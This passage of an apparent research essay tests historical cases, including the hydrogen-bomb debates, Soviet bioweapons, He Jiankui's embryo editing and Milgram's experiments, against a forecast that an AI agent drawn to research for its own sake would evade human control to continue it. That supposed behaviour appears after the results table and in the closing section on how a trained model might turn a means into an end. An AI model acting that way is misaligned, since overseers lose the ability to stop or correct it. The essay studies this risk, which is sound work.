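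Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex by James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. They warned that the Super might become a weapon of genocide and wrote, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." If the Soviet Union built one and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex, which called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. Unlike the six, who favoured giving up the weapon unconditionally, Fermi and Rabi would have made this depend on the Soviet response.

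Oppenheimer's private view was less absolute than the annex he signed. On October 21, he had written to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, because they had always known somebody had to do it. He worried that Congress and the military had come to see the Super as the way to save the country. The annex is still a clear ethical objection, but the letter suggests he objected more to the national commitment than to the research.

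### The design that changed minds

The commissioners did not think they could settle the matter alone, as they explained in a report that the State Department later printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. President Harry Truman directed them on January 31, 1950, to continue developing the Super. Four days earlier, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, had confessed in writing. His case influenced Truman's second directive, issued six weeks after the first, for an all-out programme.

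Oppenheimer considered stepping down as chair in 1950 because he had advised against what was now a large part of the programme. The commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, urged him to stay, and he did. He later testified that the committee never raised the moral and political questions again and gave advice only on how to proceed.

Work on the Super made little progress for a year. Calculations by Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, indicated that the existing design would fail or would require giving up too many atomic bombs to be worth building. Early in 1951, Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned hardest for the Super, found a new approach based partly on an idea of Ulam's.

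In June 1951, Dean brought together in Princeton everyone he thought could contribute, with Oppenheimer presiding. They worked through Teller's idea at a blackboard for two days. Teller, Fermi and the physicist Hans Bethe contributed the most, and Oppenheimer was also very active. Dean testified in 1954 that everyone at the table, including Oppenheimer, was enthusiastic. Within four days of the meeting, Dean had committed the commission to a new plant that it had no money for in its budget. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952.

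Less than two years before the Princeton meeting, Fermi had called the hydrogen bomb evil in any light. He had also spent part of the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos working on calculations for it. He therefore meets the conditions of having objected to the work and taken part in it. But Dean described the mood of the meeting, not Fermi's own reasons, so there is little evidence that the work attracted Fermi.

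### "Technically sweet" in its context

Oppenheimer explained his change of mind in April 1954 to a board considering whether he should keep his security clearance. One charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and slowed its development. The government published the testimony with cuts that year and later declassified it in full (Federation of American Scientists, *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*). *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by the historian Richard Polenberg (2002), is an abridged version.

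Oppenheimer told the board that he could not imagine the committee writing its 1949 report in the same tone if it had known what it learned by early 1951. His general reason was that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about how to use it only afterward, as they had with the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making.

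Three days later, the board's chairman, Gordon Gray, asked whether Oppenheimer had become more concerned about the bomb as it became more practicable. Oppenheimer answered that he had become less concerned about developing it. He said the 1949 programme made so little technical sense that people could also argue against wanting the weapon even if the country could have it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". That left the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb.

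If we take these answers at face value, Oppenheimer acted against ethics he had stated. He had objected to the weapon because it would kill vast numbers of civilians. The new design didn't change that and, if anything, made the danger more real. Yet he stopped opposing development once he saw how the weapon could be built.

Oppenheimer's testimony also contains a less striking explanation, that his estimate of the facts changed while his ethics stayed the same. A design that worked for American physicists would presumably work for Soviet ones too. He told the board that if he and his colleagues had had the later technical knowledge, they would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the bomb out of enemy hands and would have recommended going ahead at full speed. In their account of the debate, the historians Galison and Bernstein discuss both whether the country could build such a weapon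 in good conscience and whether, given its view of Stalin's intentions, it could morally decline to.

The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, was trying to show that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb for suspect reasons, so it was safer for Oppenheimer to cite technical quality than politics. When Robb asked about "moral qualms", Oppenheimer suggested leaving out the word "moral", though he admitted to having qualms. Later he spoke more freely of moral scruples and said he believed they would have led him to oppose dropping a hydrogen bomb on Japan.

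Robb also asked Oppenheimer whether he had felt such scruples between 1942 and 1945, when he supported early work on fusion weapons. Oppenheimer said that of course he had, but he had continued because the work was exploration and not the preparation of a weapon. A scientist who makes that distinction can keep going for a long time, since each step can count as finding out whether the next is possible. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee had rejected that distinction for the Super, writing that nobody could explore the weapon without developing and test-firing it.

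Oppenheimer played a limited part in the later work. He advised the commission, chaired the meeting in Princeton and thought one of his ideas was used in the finished devices, but he did not return to Los Alamos to build them. He passes the test, though nobody can separate how much the design attracted him from how much it convinced him that the Soviet Union would succeed.

### Bethe's objection and his later work

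Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described his own hesitation to the same board. Teller visited him in October 1949 and asked him to return full time to work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe was impressed by Teller's technical ideas but thought it would be terrible to develop an even bigger bomb. He consulted Oppenheimer, who seemed equally undecided. He then talked at length with his friends, the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. They agreed that even the winner of a war fought with hydrogen bombs would lose what it had been fighting for, and Bethe telephoned Teller to refuse.

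In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1950) argued publicly against the weapon. He wrote that the West disagreed with the Soviet Union mainly about means. Americans had little objection to the professed Soviet aim of a decent living standard for everyone, but they abhorred labour camps and the suppression of free speech, so they would invalidate their own cause by fighting for it with mass slaughter. He also doubted the weapon's military value, because the United States had more large cities than the Soviet Union and many of them were near the sea.

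Bethe published his views despite official interference. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the Atomic Energy Commission had *Scientific American* delete passages from one of his articles, and that the magazine burned 3,000 copies of the original version. The magazine's editors did not think any of the deleted material was secret.

The Korean War broke out in June 1950, and Bethe offered to work on the hydrogen bomb after all. He worked on it part time from Cornell University, with a student as his assistant, and later spent eight months at Los Alamos before the November 1952 test. "Maybe I have done the wrong thing, but I have done it," he told the board.

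In his article, Bethe had accepted one reason for building the bomb, which was to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. He and eleven other physicists had proposed that the United States pledge never to use the weapon first. Someone with that view could work on a deterrent without contradicting himself, but Bethe's regret suggests he did not think the exception fully covered what he did.

Bethe told the board that he started work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 mainly because he hoped to prove it impossible. He thought the United States would be safer if neither side could build one than if both did. After Teller's new idea ended that hope, he thought the United States should have the weapon first and as soon as possible.

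Bethe meets the conditions of objection and participation but not attraction. He admired the 1951 idea, calling it a stroke of genius and likening it to the discovery of relativity, though not in importance. But he had also admired Teller's ideas in October 1949, when he refused to take part. By the following June, the situation had changed because the country was at war.

Bethe's work on the atomic bomb does not qualify either, because he had stated no objection that he could override. He testified that he had paid little attention to the work's moral implications until about the time of Hiroshima, because he and his colleagues had a very hard job to do and wanted to finish it. His absorption in an assigned task is closer to task persistence than to a research drive.

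### Physicians in the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly continued to develop them. Some of the people who worked on them were physicians. Ken Alibek, a military doctor from Kazakhstan, became first deputy director of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that did much of the work. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and described his career in *Biohazard* (1999), a memoir written with the journalist Stephen Handelman.

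Alibek, a doctor who developed weapons that spread disease, had accepted a code against such work, but it was less definite than the Hippocratic tradition. He graduated in 1975, when Soviet doctors swore an oath that the state had introduced in 1971. It committed them to protecting health and treating the sick, and also to following communist morality and remembering their responsibility to the Soviet state. A young doctor could persuade himself that secret military work fulfilled his duty to the state, even though it violated his duty to protect health.

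In the memoir, Alibek recalls an official telling him at the start that the treaty prohibited such weapons, that the Americans had signed it too, and that they were surely lying. Alibek believed him, and he also describes ambition, the privileges of rank and pride in technical success. In December 1991, he visited American facilities with an official delegation and became convinced that the United States had no offensive programme. He resigned soon afterwards.

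The timing suggests that fear of the enemy had been an important motive, because the scientific problems were as interesting in 1992 as they had been a year earlier. But the Soviet Union was collapsing that month, which gave Alibek, a Kazakh officer in Moscow, other reasons to leave. His memoir is limited evidence, because a defector writing for American readers had good reason to emphasize that his superiors had deceived him, and one man's account cannot show what drove his colleagues. His pride in success is some evidence that the problems attracted him, but it does not show that their appeal led him to override his oath, so on this evidence he does not pass the test.

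### He Jiankui's principles and his experiment

In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, by altering the gene CCR5. Changes made to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations.

The same week, *The CRISPR Journal* published *Draft Ethical Principles for Therapeutic Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, which He had written with four colleagues. One of its five principles restricts gene editing to serious disease and requires the medical need to outweigh the risks. The twins had no disease to treat, and doctors could already reliably prevent a father from passing on HIV during fertility treatment by washing the sperm. The editing therefore exposed the girls to risks, including unintended changes to their DNA, for very little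 medical benefit. The journal retracted the article a few months later because the authors had not disclosed the experiment.

He Jiankui's principles appeared after he had edited the embryos, so they may have been a justification prepared in advance for the announcement. A blog post he wrote in February 2017 is better evidence that he had objected earlier. In it, he said it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for reproduction before scientists had solved the safety problems. According to Chinese investigators, he began recruiting couples the following month.

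Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had also forged an ethics approval and deliberately avoided supervision. They found that other people had taken blood tests in place of the volunteers, because Chinese rules barred HIV-positive men from this kind of fertility treatment. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

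The investigators and the court said He Jiankui was motivated by fame and profit. Chinese authorities had an interest in blaming one rogue scientist, so their account is not conclusive. But the technique was already widely available, and his experiment stood out mainly because he was the first to carry it through to a birth. This suggests that the prestige of being first motivated him more than the appeal of an unsolved problem. In this respect, he looks more like a research agent that seeks a high score. He violated ethics he had stated, but it has not been shown that attraction to the problem led him to do so.

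| Person | Earlier objection or code | What he then did | Evidence that the work attracted him | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Signed the annex against the Super | Advised on the programme and chaired the Princeton meeting | His own testimony | Passes, with reservations |
| Fermi | Called the weapon evil in any light | Worked on calculations in 1950 and 1951 | Dean's impression of the whole meeting | Fails for lack of evidence |
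| Bethe | Published an article against it | Worked on it from 1950 | Admired the idea but gave other reasons | Fails |
| Alibek | Took the Soviet physician's oath | Helped to run the weapons programme | Pride, alongside fear and ambition | Fails for lack of evidence |
| He | Published a warning and ethical principles | Edited embryos that became children | Little; authorities cited fame and profit | Fails for lack of evidence |

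Oppenheimer, Fermi, Bethe and Alibek may have overridden their own ethics, but they did work that their governments wanted and did not defy the people who directed them. He Jiankui did defy his overseers, but there is no good evidence that he did so because the science attracted him. So none of the five shows both features of the forecast about AI, in which an agent is drawn to research for its own sake and evades human control to continue it.

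### Scientists who objected or held back

Most scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had finished their main work on the atomic bomb by the spring of 1945. Germany surrendered in May, and some of them began to discuss what the government should do with the weapon. In a June report, a committee of seven under James Franck, a German-born physicist and Nobel laureate, advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island.

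The Franck Report mainly argued that if the United States introduced the atomic bomb by destroying a city without warning, it would find it hard to win the trust needed for an international agreement to control such weapons. According to the report, other countries would soon be able to build them after the war, and an agreement would be the only protection.

The government asked a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, for their views on using the bomb. In his 1954 testimony, as given by Polenberg, Oppenheimer said that a petition from a distinguished group of scientists, probably the Franck Report, had prompted the request. He recalled that the panel had known nothing useful about Japan's military situation and had believed an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so. They did not think that being scientists qualified them to decide the question, but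 they doubted that an explosion over a desert would impress Japan's leaders.

In July, Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists. They could choose among five options.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a prompt surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
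| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll's most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is ambiguous. It could mean an explosion over a nearly empty area or an attack on a military target in a city. The poll is therefore less clear evidence that the scientists opposed the bombing than it is often taken to be. Only 13% chose to withhold the bomb from military use altogether. A large majority did favour giving Japan another chance to surrender before full use, but the government did not do this in the way they proposed.

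The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government to study atomic bombs, drafted a petition to President Truman. The version dated July 17 had 70 signatures, including his own. The signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. The petition went through military channels, and Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

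These scientists took their ethics seriously enough to challenge official policy during a war. But they are weak examples of people resisting the pull of research, because they had already built the weapon and were objecting to one way of using it. Daniels did not ask whether work on the weapon should stop. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in late 1944, is a clearer example because he gave up the work itself.

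Szilard's campaign also drew one of the most direct statements of attraction to the work, from Teller, who declined to sign the petition. In early July 1945, Teller wrote to Szilard that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that he had worked on the project "because the problems interested me". He denied that he had merely done his duty. Because the letter was private and written at the time, it is better evidence of motive than testimony given years later at a security hearing. However, Teller also wrote that Szilard's objections had not convinced him and that he saw no chance of outlawing any one weapon. He felt guilty about the work but held no principle against doing it, so he does not meet the condition of objection.

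Biologists came closer to giving up attractive work in 1974. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, which made many new experiments possible. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread, and he postponed the experiment.

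In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories around the world to defer certain kinds of recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the hazards better. Several signers were leaders in the new field, so they could have done the experiments themselves. By Berg's later account, researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, although it was voluntary.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The American National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

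The moratorium is good evidence that a whole field of scientists, not just one person, can hold back from work they find compelling. Holding back was easier for them than for the physicists of 1949, however. The moratorium postponed experiments for months, whereas Conant's annex called for never producing the Super. Scientists who waited did not have to fear that an enemy would use the delay to build a weapon, and they could expect rival laboratories to wait too. Self-interest also played some part, since lawyers at Asilomar warned participants about their liability if an experiment harmed someone, and many scientists hoped that regulating themselves would prevent stricter laws.

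## Why they went on: curiosity and the rival explanations

When a scientist says that a problem was too interesting to leave alone, he may be describing his motive at the time or excusing himself afterwards. One way to tell is to look for a moment when one of his reasons disappeared and the others remained. This happened in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build the bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, but almost all of them stayed.

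### Rotblat's departure and his colleagues' reasons

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team at the beginning of 1944, was an exception. He first explained publicly why he had left four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). He had believed that science should serve mankind, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* quotes him calling the idea of using his knowledge to make such a weapon "abhorrent". In a passage reproduced in Miller (2005), Rotblat recalls that he got past this objection when he gradually "worked out a rationale" that only an Allied bomb and the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using one. In his scenario, the Allies would never use theirs.

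In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this betrayed an ally, because thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said he had already realized on arrival that his fear of a German bomb was groundless, because even the Americans, with all their resources intact, were still far from success. According to the biographical account *Joseph Rotblat*, he kept working, unhappily, because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned late that year that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

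Rotblat wondered why others who had joined for the same reason did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity, a strong urge to find out whether the calculations were right. These colleagues thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test at Alamogordo, New Mexico. Others would have waited until the war ended, because they believed the bomb would save many American lives in the fight against Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat did not say which of the last two reasons was more common.

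He also described all three groups together as a minority with a social conscience. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. His ranking covers only the people who felt some conflict, and he gave no names or numbers. Some of the conversations took place long after the war, when his colleagues had had time to settle on an explanation. Security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons with anyone once he said he was leaving, so he could not question people when their answers would have been most useful.

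Still, there is reason to believe the many physicists who said they went on out of curiosity, because it was not the most flattering answer. A physicist who wanted to look better in 1950 could have said that he had saved soldiers' lives, and some did. But the test would satisfy their curiosity, while someone with a research drive in the strict sense would have moved on to the next question.

### Fear, deference, loyalty and career

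Fear of Germany explains why many scientists joined. In a July 1945 draft of the petition he circulated in Chicago, Szilard wrote that until recently the signers had to reckon with the possibility of an atomic attack on the United States (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 1945). Fear explains less well why people stayed. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Rotblat was the only wartime Los Alamos scientist who left for moral reasons. Nielsen writes that the physicist Robert Wilson joined on principle, after thinking hard about Nazi Germany and what its physicists and industry could do. When Germany surrendered, Wilson half-heartedly considered leaving but stayed, and he later regretted staying. After the Alamogordo test, he told an exuberant Richard Feynman, whom he had recruited, that they had made a terrible thing.

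That people like Wilson stayed shows they had some reason to continue besides the one they had given for joining. The war with Japan gave them one such reason, so their staying does not prove that they continued out of interest in the problem.

The best evidence of deference to government is in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), the letter in which Teller said that the problems interested him. He wrote that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in how it was used. He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and that scientists should help by making the facts known. Curiosity led Teller to work on the bomb, and deference meant that he did not have to decide what should happen to it. This combination may have been common, since Rotblat described the untroubled majority in similar terms. But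 it was not universal, because most of the Chicago scientists who answered the July 1945 poll wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb.

The best evidence for loyalty to colleagues as a motive comes from a later generation of weapons scientists. In 1987 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson arrived at Livermore, in California, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. In an interview with the physician and anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he described the weeks before a nuclear test, when designers could work 70 or 80 hours a week and some slept on cots in their offices. Each test needed large teams of chemists, engineers and machinists, who bonded tightly, and people spoke of a psychological letdown afterward.

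Loyalty and absorption in the work rose and fell together in these weeks, so Gusterson's description cannot show which of them kept people working. Rotblat's list of reasons does not include loyalty, although a person who stays for his friends may not think of that as a reason.

Some critics of the laboratories say that people worked there for career and pay. The Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes nuclear weapons, quotes Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites*, in which a former laboratory administrator, Donald King, says that most employees took the job because they needed work and the pay was good. His impression was that most had never thought much about the morality of what they did. An essay published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation attributes the choice to "the siren call of rapid advancement and unlimited opportunity". King had quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, and neither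 he nor the essay gives figures. The colleagues who told Rotblat that they feared for their careers are better evidence, because they were admitting their own motives.

### Scientists who saw no conflict

Most of the weapons scientists Gusterson met did not think their work was wrong or even doubtful, whereas every explanation so far assumes that the scientist did and went on anyway. Gusterson had been a peace activist and, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), spent two and a half years on his research at Livermore. He met many Democrats there, some of whom had marched for civil rights or against the Vietnam War, though he had expected conservatives who feared communist domination. About three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians, and most of them saw little conflict between their faith and their job.

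This was possible because they were sure that the weapons existed to deter, so nobody would ever use them. One scientist told Gusterson that he felt more comfortable working on nuclear weapons for this reason, and that he could never work on conventional ones because that would be immoral. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton called such certainty a form of denial.

Gusterson argued that the laboratory helped to produce these convictions. In his account, newcomers gradually become weapons scientists as the institution reshapes their beliefs, vocabulary, fears and pleasures. This would explain how they could continue the work without overriding their ethics, since their ethics would already have changed. However, some employees may have arrived with the same convictions, and people who could not accept them had good reason to apply elsewhere. Interviews with those who stayed cannot distinguish between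 these possibilities. The convictions were also not always convenient, as MIT News reports that some scientists suffered for their work, especially Christians whose local churches attacked Livermore in the 1980s.

Another reason for building nuclear weapons disappeared in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Nuclear testing ended the next year, and according to Gusterson this caused the designers some pain, because the experiments in their kind of science were now forbidden. If fear had been their main motive, they should have welcomed the ban. In a bargain with the Clinton administration, the laboratories received more money for not testing than they had received for testing. They used it to build an enormous programme of simulations to maintain the stockpile and train new designers. A later warhead project was meant partly to give younger designers something to do.

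A group with a research drive might well behave like this, by finding a permitted way to continue after an order to stop. But an organization protecting its budget would do the same, and so would people who sincerely worried that ageing warheads might fail. The designers missed testing and negotiated for a substitute, but they obeyed the ban and did not test in secret.

### Reasons that change in the telling

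Nielsen suspects that Oppenheimer's talk of irresistible problems was partly an excuse. He thinks Oppenheimer acted out of genuine fear of the Nazis and also ambition. But he finds Oppenheimer's later comments about continuing until Hiroshima and Nagasaki strained, as if Oppenheimer were looking for a justification. He points to the farewell speech at Los Alamos in November 1945, in which Oppenheimer told his colleagues that they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", and that a scientist cannot stop such a thing.

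The suspicion is plausible because, if any scientist would have gone on, neither Oppenheimer nor his audience has to answer for having done so. The same would apply to his remark about "technically sweet" problems in the 1954 testimony. But Nielsen offers the suspicion as his impression, and Oppenheimer's explanation could be true even if it is self-serving.

Teller revised his motives in the opposite direction. Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Martian perspectives* that Teller sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, which his 1945 letter contradicts. In his memoirs, some five decades after the letter, he wrote that he could no longer agree with the person who had written it, and that releasing the atomic "ghost" from its bottle had been "our job as scientists". He had denied in 1945 that duty was his motive and named interest instead, but by the end of his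 life he gave duty as the reason. So scientists sometimes use curiosity as an excuse, and sometimes they act out of curiosity and later conceal it with a different excuse.

Teller's 1945 letter to Szilard also needs careful reading, because he did not write it for Szilard alone. He sent a copy to Oppenheimer, his director, with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views. Transcriptions of the letter also differ in one sentence. In the *atomicarchive* version, Teller writes that if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, "I should quit working." Wellerstein's version has "keep working", which would mean that ethics could not stop Teller. But Wellerstein himself interprets Teller as saying that morality could stop him, so "keep" is probably a copying error. If so, Teller put a limit on his curiosity, although nobody knows whether he would have respected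 it.

### What Milgram's participants were following

Historical documents cannot show what a scientist would have done without a particular motive, but experiments can vary the motives. The best-known experiments on people who continue with something they find objectionable are the ones the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each volunteer to act as a teacher and give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every mistake in a memory task. The shocks rose in 30 steps of 15 volts, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the 450-volt shock.

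Milgram concluded that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher instead proposed "engaged followership", in which people do harm under direction because they identify with the project and its leaders and so believe they are doing right. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney point out that the volunteers were visibly torn between the experimenter's appeals and the learner's, whereas people who had stopped feeling responsible might have calmly ignored the learner's screams.

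Part of the case for engaged followership comes from Milgram's papers at Yale. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues studied what participants wrote to Milgram afterwards and found that the participants' happiness at having taken part was what most needed explaining. Milgram himself wondered in his unpublished notebooks whether "cooperation" was a better word than "obedience".

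More evidence comes from the prods the experimenter used when a volunteer hesitated. He began with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." Only the last is clearly an order. In replications by the psychologist Jerry Burger, 64% of participants continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and nobody after the fourth. But volunteers heard the order only after resisting the other three prods, so those who heard it were already the most determined to stop.

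Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority*, removed this problem by giving each participant only one kind of prod. For ethical reasons, they replaced the shocks with a task in which a hundred people, recruited by email, had to pick an insulting word for each of 30 groups in photographs. The photographs began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park. After each one, participants saw their prod and could continue or stop.

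| Prod | Average number of pictures reached | Reached the last picture | Also completed the final questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Please continue" | 21.7 | 24% | 68% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 26.9 | 64% | 88% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 23.0 | 56% | 64% |
| "You have no other choice, you must continue" | 19.5 | 44% | 52% |

The appeal to the experiment did best on all three measures, as engaged followership predicts. Participants who answered the final questions also reported identifying much more with the study's scientific goals than with the researchers, which suggests that they cared more about the project than about the people running it.

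The paper also concludes that people do not naturally obey orders, but the results support this less well. Of the 25 people who received the order, 11 (44%) reached the last picture, compared with 6 of the 25 (24%) who received the polite request. The groups were small, but this difference does not show that orders backfire. The second prod may have worked simply because it gave people a reason to continue with something unpleasant. The prods that independent judges saw as appeals to science were also the ones they saw as justifications, with a perfect correlation between the two, so a reason unconnected with science might have worked as well.

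Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested the role of science more directly by presenting the same picture task as either neuroscience or social science. They expected people to go further for neuroscience, which the public tends to see as more scientific. In the first study, 198 postgraduates completed an average of 22.8 pictures for neuroscience and 18.1 for social science. A second study found a difference in the same direction, but a third did not. The third took place in late 2020, and the researchers suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science. That may be so, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

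Recordings in the Yale archive raise a more serious objection. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that Milgram's experimenter had recorded immediately after the sessions, 46 of them with volunteers who had gone to 450 volts. Jarrett (2017) reports in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* that 72% of these obedient volunteers said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, and fewer than 25% mentioned the importance of the experiment. Only six of all 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific". The happy letters came weeks or months later, after Milgram had explained to participants what they had contributed to.

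Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, replied that the interviews confirm their theory because the volunteers had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, as one would expect of people who identify with a scientific project. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, answered that different volunteers continued in different ways. Their answer fits the interviews better. People can trust an experimenter because they identify with science or because they suppose Yale would not allow a killing, and if both count as engaged followership, the theory becomes hard to refute.

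Doubt about the shocks also changes what the experiments show. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, which compared how volunteers behaved with how strongly they believed the learner was in pain. In most versions of the experiment, those who were fully convinced of the pain stopped earlier on average. So some of the 65% were not overriding their ethics, because they thought nobody was being hurt. But the older explanation still has defenders. According to Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, the researcher Emilie Caspar combined new shock experiments with interviews of people who had taken part in mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda, and argued that we should believe those who say they were just following orders.

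None of these theories is about the attraction of a problem. Milgram's volunteers had no puzzle to solve, and engaged followership explains their behaviour as commitment to someone else's project. Followers of a project stop when its leader calls a halt, whereas someone with a strong research drive would be tempted to continue. In one of Milgram's variations, the experimenter told the volunteer to stop while the learner insisted on going on. Scientific American lists it among three conditions in which nobody reached 450 volts.

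### Why famous cases give no rate

Famous cases cannot show how often scientists set aside their scruples because the work attracts them, since a physicist who turned down an invitation on ethical grounds and spent the war on something else leaves historians little to write about.

The historical record could greatly overstate how often scientists give in to the attraction of work they object to. Suppose that 1,000 scientists object to a project they find fascinating, and that 50 of them join it anyway. Historians write about 40 of those 50, and about 10 of the 950 who refused. Of the 50 scientists in the history books, 40, or 80%, joined the project, but only 5% of the original 1,000 did.

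Only one scientist among the many at Los Alamos left on moral grounds. Even a count of everyone there would understate how often scientists refused, because people with strong objections had often declined to come. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, refused an invitation to join the British team. If Rotblat was right, most of those who did come felt no conflict to resolve either way.

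Moral refusals can also be missing from the official records. Rotblat agreed with the head of intelligence to give a purely personal reason for leaving, his worry about his wife in Poland. Anyone counting moral refusals from the official reasons would have missed his until he published an article in 1985. Others may have left with similar cover stories and never published their real reasons.

The secrecy also kept colleagues who might have followed Rotblat from learning why he had gone. Milgram's experiments suggest that this could matter, since obedience fell below 20% when two other apparent volunteers refused to go on. One example may not be enough, however. Econlib (2017) quotes Burger's finding that seeing a single person refuse had no apparent effect. Nobody at Los Alamos saw a group of colleagues leave, so the fact that nearly everyone stayed is weak evidence of how much their interest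 in the physics kept them there.

Laboratory experiments have a known number of participants, but the rates of obedience they measure depend on the setup. In *Meta-Milgram*, Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry counted 23 conditions in Milgram's research, with very different levels of obedience. When Milgram moved the baseline procedure from Yale to commercial premises in Bridgeport, the share of participants who went to 450 volts fell from 65% to 48%. There is no reason to expect either figure to hold for physicists in a secret laboratory.

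### Which motives the evidence supports

Fear of an enemy is the best-supported reason for joining weapons work. Rotblat started when he feared a German bomb and left when he knew there would not be one. Alibek resigned from the Soviet programme after a similar change of belief. Deference and a sincere belief that the work was right are well-supported reasons for staying, based on Teller's letter and Gusterson's long acquaintance with weapons designers. Some people admitted that their careers mattered. Loyalty probably mattered too, but it is hard to separate from enthusiasm for the shared task.

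Curiosity was also a real motive. Teller named it at the time, and Rotblat heard it more often than any other reason from colleagues with scruples. But in none of these cases did a scientist carry on only out of interest in the problem while still believing the work was wrong, with no enemy to fear, no job to protect and no colleagues to let down. Teller comes close, judging by what he wrote about his motives, but he was not convinced that the work was wrong, and he was doing what his government wanted. After 1992 the Livermore designers no longer had an enemy and still wanted their experiments, but they had salaries and a laboratory to protect, and they stopped testing when the government told them to.

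## How a means could become an end in a trained model

Merton's officials had careers to protect, and the weapons scientists had enemies, employers and colleagues as well as their curiosity. A language model starts with none of these, so the human cases are a useful guide to it only if training can turn a means into an end in some other way.

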